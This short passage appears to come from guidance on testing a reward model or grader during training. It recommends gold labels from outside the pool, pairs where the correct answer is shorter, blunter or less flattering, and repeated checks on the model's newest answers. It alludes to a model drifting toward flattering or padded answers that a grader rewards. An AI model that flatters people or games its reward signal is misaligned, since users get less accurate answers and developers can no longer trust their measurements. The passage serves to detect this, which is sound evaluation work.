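A better test uses labels from outside the pool, such as gold items, and includes many pairs where the correct answer is shorter, blunter or less flattering than the wrong one. The developer should also repeat the test on the model's newest answers during training, since a habit that was rare at the start may have become common.
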